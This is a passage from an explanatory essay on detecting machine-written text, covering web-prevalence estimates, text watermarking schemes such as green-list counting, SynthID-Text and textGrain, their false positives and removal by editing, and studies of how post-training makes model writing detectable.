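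A verdict on a single bilingual page would be very unreliable. The study estimates that about 20% of such pages contained machine text in August 2026. With a false positive rate of 28.5%, more than half of the detector's flags would be wrong, even if it caught every machine-made page. The corrected total can still be informative.

The August 2026 total was about 24% (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was about 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for commercial (.com) addresses and about 6% for government and educational ones.

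The interval probably understates the uncertainty. Nobody has a labelled sample of recent machine-made web pages, so the detector's true positive rate has to come from benchmarks. For English, it ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the benchmark. For other languages, the only figure was 36%, from a collection of text generated by 2023 models. If the true positive rate changed after 2022, the data can't separate that change from a change in the amount of machine text, so the answer depends partly on what is assumed about that rate. The second detector, Binoculars, added little because its true and false positive rates were almost equal on web pages. The statistical model also treats pages as independent, even though pages from the same site tend to resemble each other.

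The true share could be higher than 24%, because at least two of the known biases lower the estimate. Any early machine text on the control pages counts as a false positive, and the two detectors tend to miss the same machine texts.

### Why the difference might persist

None of this helps if δ goes to zero. People who expect it to stay above zero point first to what developers are trying to build. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a model that helps people with moderate English skills. A good one would write better than its users, and that difference should make its text detectable. Bradley Emi, Pangram's chief technology officer, makes a related claim in the company's *The State of Academic Integrity & AI Detection 2025* (2025) that, because of how developers train them, language models are not the average of all human writing. The argument depends on what customers want, though.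 The developer of a ghostwriting tool has good reason to make its output resemble ordinary human prose.

Detector companies can also respond to each new model. Pangram says it publishes new benchmark results whenever a laboratory updates its models, and that dealing with data drift in advance is one of its research priorities. Sometimes a detector may not need retraining. According to Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate*, its co-founder Max Spero reported within 12 hours of GPT-5's release that the existing detector caught the new model's text about as often as it caught text from earlier models. This is weak evidence because Pangram sells the detector, and Ren and colleagues' results for GPT 5.4 suggest that existing detectors don't always work as well on a new model.

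Tewari objects that constantly gathering new data and retraining is expensive, and that detectors inevitably lag behind the models they are meant to catch. How much the lag matters depends on the use. An update that arrives two months late doesn't help a teacher who had to grade an essay in the meantime, but a researcher studying an archive can run the new version on the old texts.

A further argument is that progress in language models also improves detectors. To escape a perfect detector, a generator would have to remove every difference between its output and human writing that is large enough to detect. Desai and colleagues found that more capable models make better judges, which fits this view.

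The predictions on this side were vaguer than Feizi's. In 2023, Chakraborty and colleagues were hopeful that detection would be "possible under most of the settings", but they gave no date, error rate or length of text. The conference version, *Position* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024), describes detection as consistently feasible unless the distributions of human and machine text are indistinguishable everywhere. That claim seems hard to refute, because any failure could mean that the detector had too little text.

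Wu and colleagues were right that machine text is easier to detect in longer documents, at least for ordinary ones, and their theorem may help explain why detectors can do well on a whole document and badly on a sentence. The documents in Desai and colleagues' tests averaged perhaps 40 sentences, and the results imply a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.97 between human and machine documents. If sentences were independent, Wu and colleagues' bound would allow a TV that high even if the TV between single sentences were only about 0.08. The best possible detector would then be right about a single sentence 54% of the time.

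## The argument for marking output at the source

A developer can deliberately create a gap between human and machine writing, whereas both arguments so far treat the gap as a by-product of training. Wherever a model has several good words to choose from, the developer can use a secret key to influence the choice, and anyone who holds the key can test for that influence later. On this view, detection could last even if the model's unmarked writing became identical to a person's, because the test doesn't depend on how human the prose looks.

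### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a simple watermark of this kind in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. Because the split depends on the preceding token, no word is always green. The program adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then samples as usual. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance and only "overcast" is green, a bonus of 1 raises its probability to 73%.

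The bonus hardly affects a word that has no good alternative. If the right word has a probability of 99.9% and is red, giving every alternative the bonus lowers that probability only to 99.7%.

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists from the key and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need access to the model. Let *N* be the number of tokens, *G* the number that are green and *γ* the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The test statistic is

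z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. In a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green, chance would give about 100 green tokens. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. About one in 70,000 unmarked texts of that length would reach that count.

The evidence builds up quickly with length, even when the green share stays at 65%:

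| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance of at least this many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

This is the counting test from the many-samples argument, except that the developer sets the size of the difference instead of hoping that it persists. The random lists don't depend on topic or style, so a student who happens to write like a machine should be no more likely than anyone else to use green words. Repeated phrases can still distort the count, so detectors may count each combination of a token and its context only once.

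The scheme changes the model's writing slightly. Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the key makes one of them green. Averaged over all keys, a bonus of 1 lowers the more likely word from 90% to about 86%. A larger bonus makes the signal stronger but distorts the writing more, so the developer has to compromise.

### Replacing the dice

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a way to avoid this distortion. A model already uses random numbers to choose among likely words. Aaronson suggested leaving the probabilities unchanged and computing those numbers from the key and the last few words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a Monopoly game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as good as random, but someone who knows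 pi could later check whether the recorded moves match its digits.

In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the context determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. The program then chooses the token with the largest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for that token. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5 and their *r* values are 0.9 and 0.4, the results are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.4² = 0.16, so the program chooses "overcast" over "grey". For an obscure synonym with a probability of 0.01, even an *r* of 0.9 would give only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Averaged over keys, each token's chance of being chosen is exactly *p*.

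The winners still tend to have high numbers, so the detector adds up −ln(1 − *r*) over the tokens in the text, where *r* is each token's number. In unmarked text, the average is 1 per token. In marked text, the average is 1.5 where the model had two equally likely choices. Over 200 such choices, the expected total is 300 instead of 200, and the standard deviation in unmarked text is only about 14. Where the model had just one possible word, the average is 1 with or without the mark, so that word doesn't help detection.

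SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, uses a knockout tournament instead. Suppose a model is completing "The weather today was cold and" and draws four candidates from its own probabilities: "grey", "overcast", "dark" and "grey" again. For each round, every possible token gets a score of 0 or 1 that depends on the key and the preceding words.

In the first round, "overcast" and "dark" might score 1 and "grey" 0, so "overcast" beats the first "grey" and "dark" beats the second. The next round uses new scores. If "overcast" now scores 0 and "dark" scores 1, the model writes "dark". The program settles ties at random.

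The scores do not depend on what the words mean, so averaged over keys, each candidate is equally likely to win and the model's probabilities stay the same. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them over the text. With one round and two equally likely words, 62.5% of chosen words have a score of 1, compared with 50% in unmarked text. Further rounds add evidence from the same word.

### Invisible without the key

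A model's output can carry a mark that only someone with the key can detect. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two words, and the key determines which one it writes. Someone without the key still sees each word half the time. Someone with the key can predict the word every time, while unmarked text would match the prediction only half the time. Over 20 such choices, unmarked text has about one chance in a million of matching every prediction.

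The TV between marked and unmarked output is therefore zero for the outsider and almost 1 for the key holder, who in effect compares text-key pairs. Watermarking makes practical use of the technical gap in the Maryland theorem, because the watermark's owner keeps the key that produces the seed.

An outsider who repeats a prompt many times may still notice that the replies tend to be the same, because Aaronson's scheme, in its basic form, picks the same word whenever the key and context are the same. The cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir solved this in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). In their scheme, the model writes without a mark until it has made enough random choices. The words written so far then help to seed the rest of the reply, so two replies almost never share a seed.

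"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" proves that no efficient program without the secret key can tell the marked model from the original, even after sending many requests of its choice. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Very short or predictable replies carry no mark.

### The watermarks now in use

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with EU law. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic reports that it had no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. Google DeepMind had earlier served watermarked replies to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference between their ratings of these replies and ratings of unmarked ones.

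By December the mark covered many models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, in every region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six of the older models may not carry it reliably when a developer changes the temperature or similar settings. The detector is in private preview for organizations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for some companies that need to check their own output. Neither of Anthropic's two accounts gives a detection rate.

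OpenAI took longer to adopt a text watermark. It had a working one by 2024 but held it back. The Decoder (2024) reported that the company considered the watermark "trivial" to bypass, for example by having another model rewrite the text. OpenAI also worried that the watermark would unfairly affect non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English. Commercial concerns may have mattered too. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* mentions an OpenAI survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark.

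In October 2026 OpenAI introduced a text watermarking scheme called textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would carry the watermark in the EU within weeks, and that developers anywhere could turn it on for their own applications. Only approved researchers and expert organizations can use the detector. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations".

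textGrain gives up some signal to keep replies varied. Its first author, Li Xiang, explained the idea to a Chinese science newspaper in an interview that 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reports. If a model is equally likely to write "warm" and "cold", half of the keys might raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The average over keys is still 50%, but even with a fixed key the model can write either word. The developer sets a budget for how much of the model's randomness the key may use up.

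This makes the mark harder to detect after people edit the text. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) studies texts of *n* tokens as *n* grows. The share of tokens that still carry the mark after editing falls as *n*^(−*p*), and the total probability the model gives to all tokens except the most likely one falls as *n*^(−*q*). Reliable detection remains possible with Aaronson's method if 2*p* + *q* < 1, while the basic form of textGrain requires *p* + *q* < 1/2.

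For unedited text (*p* = 0) with *q* = 2/3, detection eventually succeeds with Aaronson's method but is impossible with textGrain. If the model's range of choices doesn't shrink (*q* = 0), both methods have the same condition for detection, so textGrain is at a disadvantage only when text becomes increasingly predictable. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a scheme that preserves the same amount of randomness but remains detectable where textGrain does not, which shows that the disadvantage comes from textGrain's particular design.

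OpenAI tested the detector on psychology content with a target false positive rate of 1%. It found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). Rijo notes that OpenAI reported substantially lower rates for mathematics, which offers fewer ways to say the same thing.

These figures are no better than Gemini 4 Carbon's on unmarked text in the tests by Desai and colleagues, though the documents there were longer. The stronger version of the third view holds that *only* marked output will stay identifiable. That would require post-hoc detection to fail, which it hasn't for ordinary unedited prose. If it did, watermarks would become much more valuable.

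### What a positive result means

A watermark test is meant to have a mathematically guaranteed false positive rate, which post-hoc detectors can't offer, but Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that the guarantee often fails in practice. The usual calculation gives the average rate over all possible keys, but a company picks one key and uses it for everything. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average is 1%, but a company that picked one of the bad keys would wrongly flag ten times as many texts as it expected.

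The tests covered 1,000 keys for each of several text and image watermarks. For textGrain, the average false positive rate stayed near the advertised 1%, but some keys went well above it. SynthID-Text's main detector sets its threshold using a sample of unmarked text, and that threshold can be wrong for other kinds of text. On Python code, every key exceeded the intended rate. In the worst cases across text and images, detectors wrongly flagged more than 40% of unmarked items.

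Common phrases probably explain part of this. If the key uses only the preceding word, a pair such as "of the" gets the same score in every document. A key that happens to favour many common pairs will repeatedly produce high scores, and code is even more repetitive than prose.

Dao and colleagues had to rebuild textGrain from OpenAI's technical report, and Google hasn't published every detail of its deployed system, so the companies' own detectors may behave differently. For tests whose false positive rate is valid only on average over keys, Dao and colleagues suggest requiring much stronger evidence. A company with an overall target of 1% could accept a 0.5% chance of picking a bad key and a 0.5% false positive rate for a good one. It would then set the threshold at the product of the two, or one in 40,000. If the average rate over keys is no higher than that, at most one key in 200 can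 have a rate above 0.5%. The text with 130 green tokens out of 200 would still meet that threshold. The remedy doesn't work for SynthID's main detector, whose threshold depends on the sample.

Someone can also forge a mark. *Provenance, Not Proof*, an analysis from the United Nations University, cites work at ETH Zurich in which researchers learned enough about watermarking schemes from a model's replies to put a false mark on human writing. They succeeded over 80% of the time, for less than $50. The work concerns schemes studied by 2024, not Claude's current watermark, but it is a good reason not to treat a detected mark as proof that a machine wrote the text.

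Even a genuine mark shows only that a model was involved. If a person writes an article in French and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the mark although the ideas and the original wording are human. Proofreading usually leaves a much weaker signal because Claude copies most of the text unchanged, and its corrections may be too few for the test to detect the mark. Anthropic says the test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

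A negative result is even less informative, because the text could come from a person, an older model or another company's model with a different key. Checking for every provider would require a test with each provider's key, and each test adds false positives. Ten independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would together flag almost 10% of human texts.

### Signed records for files

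Images and documents can also be marked with provenance metadata, a signed record attached to the file. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The program that creates a file computes a short fingerprint of its contents, adds a statement of how it made the file, and signs both with a private key. A checker uses the matching public key to confirm who signed the record, and recomputes the fingerprint to see whether the file has changed since. Editing software can add its own signed entry.

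Unlike a watermark, the signature doesn't depend on statistics, so it works as well for a tiny image as for a large one. Nobody can feasibly forge it without the private key. Camera makers use the same standard, so it can also record where a photograph came from, which no watermark in machine output can do. Checking a signature requires only the public key, so a company can let everyone check files without helping forgers. Anthropic attaches these records to supported files that Claude produces and offers a free public checker.

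The weakness is that the record is separate from the content. Converting or re-saving a file can remove it, and a screenshot doesn't include it. Copying a paragraph from a chat window into an email also omits the record. A text watermark is copied with the text because it consists of the choice of words.

The two methods fail in different ways, so companies combine them where they can. According to Rijo, OpenAI began adding SynthID's image watermark alongside C2PA records in May 2026. On October 7 Google opened a public checking site. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presented the site as covering both Google's tools and those of its partners. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists images, video and audio, but not text, as the content it checks for SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA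 and Kakao.

Text detectors remain restricted partly because people who want to remove the mark could test their attempts against a public one, a point Alex Cui of the detection company GPTZero makes in Search Engine Journal. Tewari raised the same problem about post-hoc detectors. OpenAI's stated reason for the restriction is the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

### Editing, rewriting and unmarked models

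Even modest editing weakens text watermarks. In the textGrain tests that 樊 reports, replacing 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%. Replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

Detection may fall this steeply because each word's score depends on the words before it. If a scheme used the four preceding words, a score would survive only if all five words were unchanged. Random changes to 10% of the words would then leave 59% of the scores intact, and changes to 25% would leave 24%. A scheme that used only one preceding word would survive editing better, but common phrases would cause more false positives.

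Watermarks are harder to remove from longer documents. Jonas Geiping, one of the inventors of the green-list scheme, told Search Engine Journal that paraphrasing can remove a watermark but doesn't always, and that clearing a long document takes more than a light pass. Anthropic also expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and says that a completely rewritten text is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is reasonable when a person rewrites the text, but much less so when another model does.

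Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues show in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that this weakness extends beyond current designs. They prove that, under two assumptions, no watermark can survive every change that preserves quality. The first assumption is that the person making the changes can judge whether a new version answers the prompt as well as the old one. The second is that random changes have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of them can turn any good answer into practically any other. The final version then hardly depends on what the model first wrote, so a detector for any scheme will flag it about as often as it flags unmarked text, even if the company keeps its key secret.

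The assumptions are plausible for an essay, which has a huge number of acceptable versions. They are less plausible where a small change usually ruins the answer, although such text has little room for a watermark anyway. The theorem concerns a determined person who is willing to make many changes, and most people who paste text from a chatbot make few or none. It doesn't rule out a watermark whose removal takes substantial resources or lowers the quality of the text. The changes lead to another good answer, but not necessarily one that looks human, so a post-hoc detector might still recognize it as machine-made.

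Openly released models are a bigger gap in coverage. SynthID-Text, textGrain and Aaronson's scheme all add the watermark as a program chooses each token. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls that program and can leave the watermark out. Developers could instead put the mark in the model itself. GaussMark does this by adding a secret pattern of random noise to some of the model's internal numbers, then testing whether a text reflects that pattern. A user could still retrain the model, which might weaken the pattern, and the scheme only works if the developer chooses to add the pattern before release.

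## Whether machine writing is becoming more like human writing

Much machine text will carry no watermark, so detecting it depends on whether the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing is falling in practice. Base-model training makes a model's writing more like human writing, but post-training can make it less human-like again.

### How preferences move a model away from people

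Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training often follows, in which raters compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The first model then trains to maximize its score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. This penalty is a number β times the KL divergence from the starting model.

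The best possible trade-off has a simple form. The trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting probability times e^(score/β).

Suppose a model starts out copying the hotel replies perfectly, so its total variation distance (TV) from people is zero. Suppose raters prefer the gushing reply C to B, and B to A, each by odds of 2.5 to 1. In a standard reward model, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other.

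| Reply | Perfect copy of people | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Fine, bit loud." | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B: "It was good." | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| C: "It was a truly delightful stay." | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| TV from people | 0 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

With β = 1, the result is exactly the machine column of the original hotel table. Adding a moderate preference for enthusiasm to a perfect imitator therefore produces a TV of 0.3. Halving the penalty also reduces variety, because the model then gives the same reply three times out of four. Real training only approximates this optimum, and nobody knows the right numbers for real prose, but the example shows that machine writing can differ from human writing even when the model started as a perfect imitator.

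### Three experiments on post-training

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, tested three versions of Llama-7B: the base model, a fine-tuned version, and one with preference training on top. The tasks were answering questions from the Stack Exchange forums, some of them about code, and following general instructions. For each task and version, they ran two detectors, GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT (a quicker successor to DetectGPT), on 100 machine answers and 100 human ones. The table gives the AUROC.

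| Task and detector | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Forum questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Forum questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that preference training tends to make text easier to detect. That fits the results on the instruction task but not on the forum questions, where Fast-DetectGPT got worse and GPTZero did about as well as before. With 100 texts of each kind, chance typically moves an AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04, so the rise from 0.68 to 0.91 is much too big to be due to chance, though the fall from 0.91 to 0.84 might be.

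Length explains some of the rise. On the instruction task, sentences were about three times as long after fine-tuning and longer still after preference training, and both detectors generally did better on longer answers.

The training data may matter as well. For the instruction task, an older OpenAI model wrote the example answers, and other language models took the place of human raters. For the forum questions, people wrote the answers and voted on them. So detectability rose at every stage only where the model learned from other models. Two tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but the cause may be training on machine output rather than post-training in general.

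Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, compared eight versions of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. Their detector, DivEye, measures surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to each token. They argue that models write more evenly than people, who mix routine wording with bursts of surprising wording. DivEye summarizes each text's surprisal in nine statistics, such as how much it varies and how abruptly it changes between consecutive tokens, and a small classifier learns from these to separate human from machine texts.

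DivEye correctly identified 97.33% of the base model's texts and 100% of those from some post-trained versions. Basani and Chen say that post-training "consistently enhances detectability", but the gap is only a few texts, since 97.33% fits 4 misses in 150 or 2 in 75. If four misses were divided at random between two sets of 150 texts, all four would land in the same set about one time in eight.

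The high figure for the base model is more informative than the gap. Basani and Chen trained DivEye on text from all eight versions, including the base model, so a detector seems able to recognize base-model text when it has been trained on examples of it.

In the largest of the three experiments, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (May 2026), Anand, Singh and colleagues had pairs of models continue the openings of human texts in five genres. Each pair was a base model and its post-trained version, and the continuations had to be within 20% of the length of the human one. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

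Some of that difference comes from the prompts. The base models continued a document, while the post-trained ones were given instructions in a chat format. When Anand and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same raw text, the post-trained versions of three models still had higher detection rates, by 31, 51 and 90 percentage points. They also discarded base-model texts that degenerated into nonsense, so the 9.2% applies only to coherent ones.

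A second measure didn't involve detectors. For each position in a text, Anand and colleagues found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a huge collection of writing from before 2023. In news articles the average run was 7.8 words for base models and 5.3 for post-trained ones. The order was the same in all five genres, though the gap was small for opinion pieces. (Human texts scored highest, at 11.7 words for news, but the collection includes some of the sources they came from, which inflates their score.)

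Anand and colleagues then looked for the style inside eleven post-trained models. In each, they identified a single pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the model from its base version, and suppressed it while the model wrote. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven models, by 36 for an eighth, and by less than 10 for the other three. Suppressing random patterns in four of the models lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points, so the larger drops weren't just a result of disrupting the model.

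The change was mostly in style. In one story, the ordinary model described a storm "rolling in like an endless ocean of dark clouds", and the altered one wrote, "The rain came down so hard as we walked through it." A judge model rated the altered texts about three quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale for both fluency and relevance, and some became ungrammatical. The method looks most effective against Pangram because Anand and colleagues used Pangram's classifications to choose which pattern to suppress. Binoculars' detection rate usually fell by much less, and for two models it rose.

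The three experiments mostly indicate that post-training makes text easier to detect, but their estimates of how detectable base-model text is differ widely. None used a model close in capability to the strongest of 2026. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and most had 9 billion or fewer. The experiments also don't show which part of post-training is responsible. For models built on Llama-3.1-8B, Anand and colleagues' intervention generally worked best on the version that had been trained to imitate example answers but had not yet had preference training. For OLMo-3, it sometimes worked better on later versions.

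### What base-model text implies for the forecast

Pangram, the leading commercial detector, effectively doesn't cover base-model text. That is a serious gap, but it doesn't show that base models write like people in every measurable way. The low detection rate may reflect Pangram's training data, and DivEye's result suggests that training on base-model text can improve detection a lot.

Anand and colleagues also introduced a difference by using a common sampling setting that keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and excludes the rest. Suppose the excluded tokens would have made up 3% of choices on average. Even if the model had learned human writing perfectly, people would use about 12 of these tokens in a 400-token text and would avoid them all only about five times in a million. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities could use this to tell the texts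 apart, so the TV for such texts could be close to 1 even though Pangram flags only 9.2% of them.

The difference that today's detectors find may come largely from how companies train assistants, rather than from a limit on how well a model can imitate people. If so, a better base model won't close the gap by itself, because the company will put it through post-training too. But a company might close much of the gap quickly by training for a different style. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning models to mimic human style cut detection of creative writing from 97% to 3%.

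Most companies have little reason to offer base models instead of post-trained ones. In Anand and colleagues' tests, the judge model rated the post-trained text higher than the base text in about 94% of comparisons for fluency and 97% for relevance. People use assistants because assistants follow instructions, which base models do badly. It is not yet clear whether a company can keep the usefulness and drop the style, but the intervention on internal activity suggests that this is partly possible, at least in small models.

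### Do all models write alike?

Output that varies little should be easier to recognize. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked language models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

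In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. The answers formed two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Their baseline was pairs of answers to *different* questions, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and found that 20% to 32% of them had a similarity above 0.8. Answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same question accounts for a good part of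 the measured similarity, but not all of it.

The river was still the most common metaphor in the re-analysis, appearing in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 models and in 90.2% of the answers from 43 of the original models. The weaver was one of many minor alternatives. If people chose a river only 30% of the time, that difference alone would put the total variation distance between human and machine metaphors at 0.5 or more. If they chose it 75% of the time, the river would barely help to tell the two apart. Neither study collected answers from people, so the finding shows that models repeat themselves but not how far they are from human writers.

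Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. So the sameness is at least partly a default, as is the style that post-training produces.

For *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues took 10,272 human-written short stories from published anthologies, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five models from five companies. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words. One of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered hundreds of set questions about each story, such as how explicit its moral is or how often it jumps in time.

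A classifier using only the answers about narrative separated human from machine stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2%, a measure that gives equal weight to performance on each group. Adding the answers about style raised the score to 96.0%, and a classifier trained on the raw text reached 99.9%. The machine stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while the human ones had more flashbacks and morally ambiguous choices. Stories edited to change their style were still recognizable from their narrative, with a score of 93.9%.

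The five models' stories formed a tight group, well apart from the human ones, but each model's stories also had distinctive features. With style excluded, a classifier choosing among the five models and "human" scored 68.4%, far better than guessing. This helps explain the finding that a good judge can name the laboratory behind a text, even though the models write similarly.

The human texts in this comparison were professional fiction that editors had selected for print, taken from a book collection that dates from 2020. The models worked from only a short premise, and nobody edited their drafts. A gap between published fiction and default machine fiction doesn't imply an equally large one between students' writing and chatbots' writing, but it suggests that changing the words a model overuses wouldn't be enough to make its stories pass for human.

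### When companies change the house style

AI companies can remove a writing habit from their models once it becomes notorious. Russell and colleagues call AI style "increasingly fleeting" and say GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models. Their source for the em dash claim is a social media post, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Pangram's updated detector caught much more of GPT-5.4's text despite the missing dashes, so any one habit may matter little. Looking for dashes or the word "delve" will stop working sooner than a regularly retrained classifier that weighs many weak clues.

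So far, when companies have changed their models' house style, the writing has moved away from one recognizable manner but not necessarily closer to human writing. To lower the total variation distance (TV), a company would have to match how often people use dashes. A model that never used them would still be distinguishable, because people sometimes do.

### People may come to write like machines

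TV could also fall because human writing becomes more like the machine's. Suppose a third of hotel guests began to choose among the three replies exactly as the machine does. The human probabilities would become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and TV would drop from 0.3 to 0.2 without any change in the model.

Even a small shift in human writing toward the model's could hurt some writers badly. Suppose a detector catches 97% of machine texts and flags almost no human ones. If one writer in a hundred came to write just like the model, the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text would fall only from about 0.97 to 0.96. But the detector's false positive rate would rise from almost zero to about 1%, and nearly all the human texts it flagged would be by those writers.

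Counting words is the obvious way to look for such a shift. Russell and colleagues name "delve" and "tapestry" among the words that models overuse. If these words become more common in published writing, word counts alone can't show whether people picked them up from chatbots or chatbots wrote or edited the text.

The distinction affects estimates of how much text is machine-made. In the earlier invented example, a word appeared in 1% of abstracts before chatbots and now appears in 3% of all abstracts and 11% of machine-edited ones. Those figures implied that a fifth of abstracts were machine-edited. Suppose people had picked up the word and now used it in 2% of the abstracts they wrote alone. The machine-edited share would then be (3 − 2) ÷ (11 − 2), or a ninth.

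Language also changes for other reasons, and Ren and colleagues' test on older abstracts showed that it was already changing well before chatbots. A study of AI's influence therefore has to compare any rise in a word's use after 2022 with the earlier trend, and with the use of similar words that models don't favour.

Spontaneous conversation is better evidence than writing of whether people are adopting words that models use unusually often, because nobody can paste a chatbot's answer into it. If such a word suddenly became more common in conversation, direct copying would be an unlikely explanation. Recorded lectures are weaker evidence, since a speaker may be reading from a script that a model drafted. Even a clear increase in conversation would not show whether people had learned the word from a chatbot, from machine-edited articles or from each other.

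It would also be weak evidence about TV. Someone can adopt a dozen fashionable words and still build sentences, arguments and stories in their own way, and the *StoryScope* results suggest that those choices are enough to distinguish most human fiction from machine fiction. To measure convergence, researchers would need new writing from people who demonstrably had no help from a model. They could then check whether detectors score it as more machine-like than the same people's older work, and whether the change is larger among heavy chatbot users. Jiang and colleagues worry that repeated exposure to similar outputs will homogenize human thought, but their data consist of models' answers and people's ratings of them, which can't show whether anyone's writing has changed.

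## How detector accuracy has changed from GPT-2 to the models of 2026

Detectors did badly in early 2023, but the best ones have improved a great deal since then, apart from sharp failures on a few new models. If machine writing had been converging on human writing since 2019, detection should instead have become harder with each generation of models. The tests used different texts and thresholds, so a true positive rate (TPR) means little without its false positive rate (FPR).

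### OpenAI's two detectors

In 2019 OpenAI built a detector for GPT-2 by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model suited to text classification. OpenAI reported about 95% accuracy on text from the largest GPT-2 model. That figure doesn't separate false flags from misses.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested the GPT-2 detector on text from four much newer models. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged more than 98% of the machine passages but also 95% of the human ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 depending on the genre and the model, and on news articles it was below 0.5 for all four models. The detector had only learned what GPT-2's text looked like. Its failure doesn't show that the newer models wrote like people, because three commercial detectors separated the same passages well.

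OpenAI released a second detector in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that it caught 26% of machine text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. This 17-point gap shows only that the total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine texts in OpenAI's test was at least 0.17. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July over its "low rate of accuracy", according to a CNN headline cited in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024).

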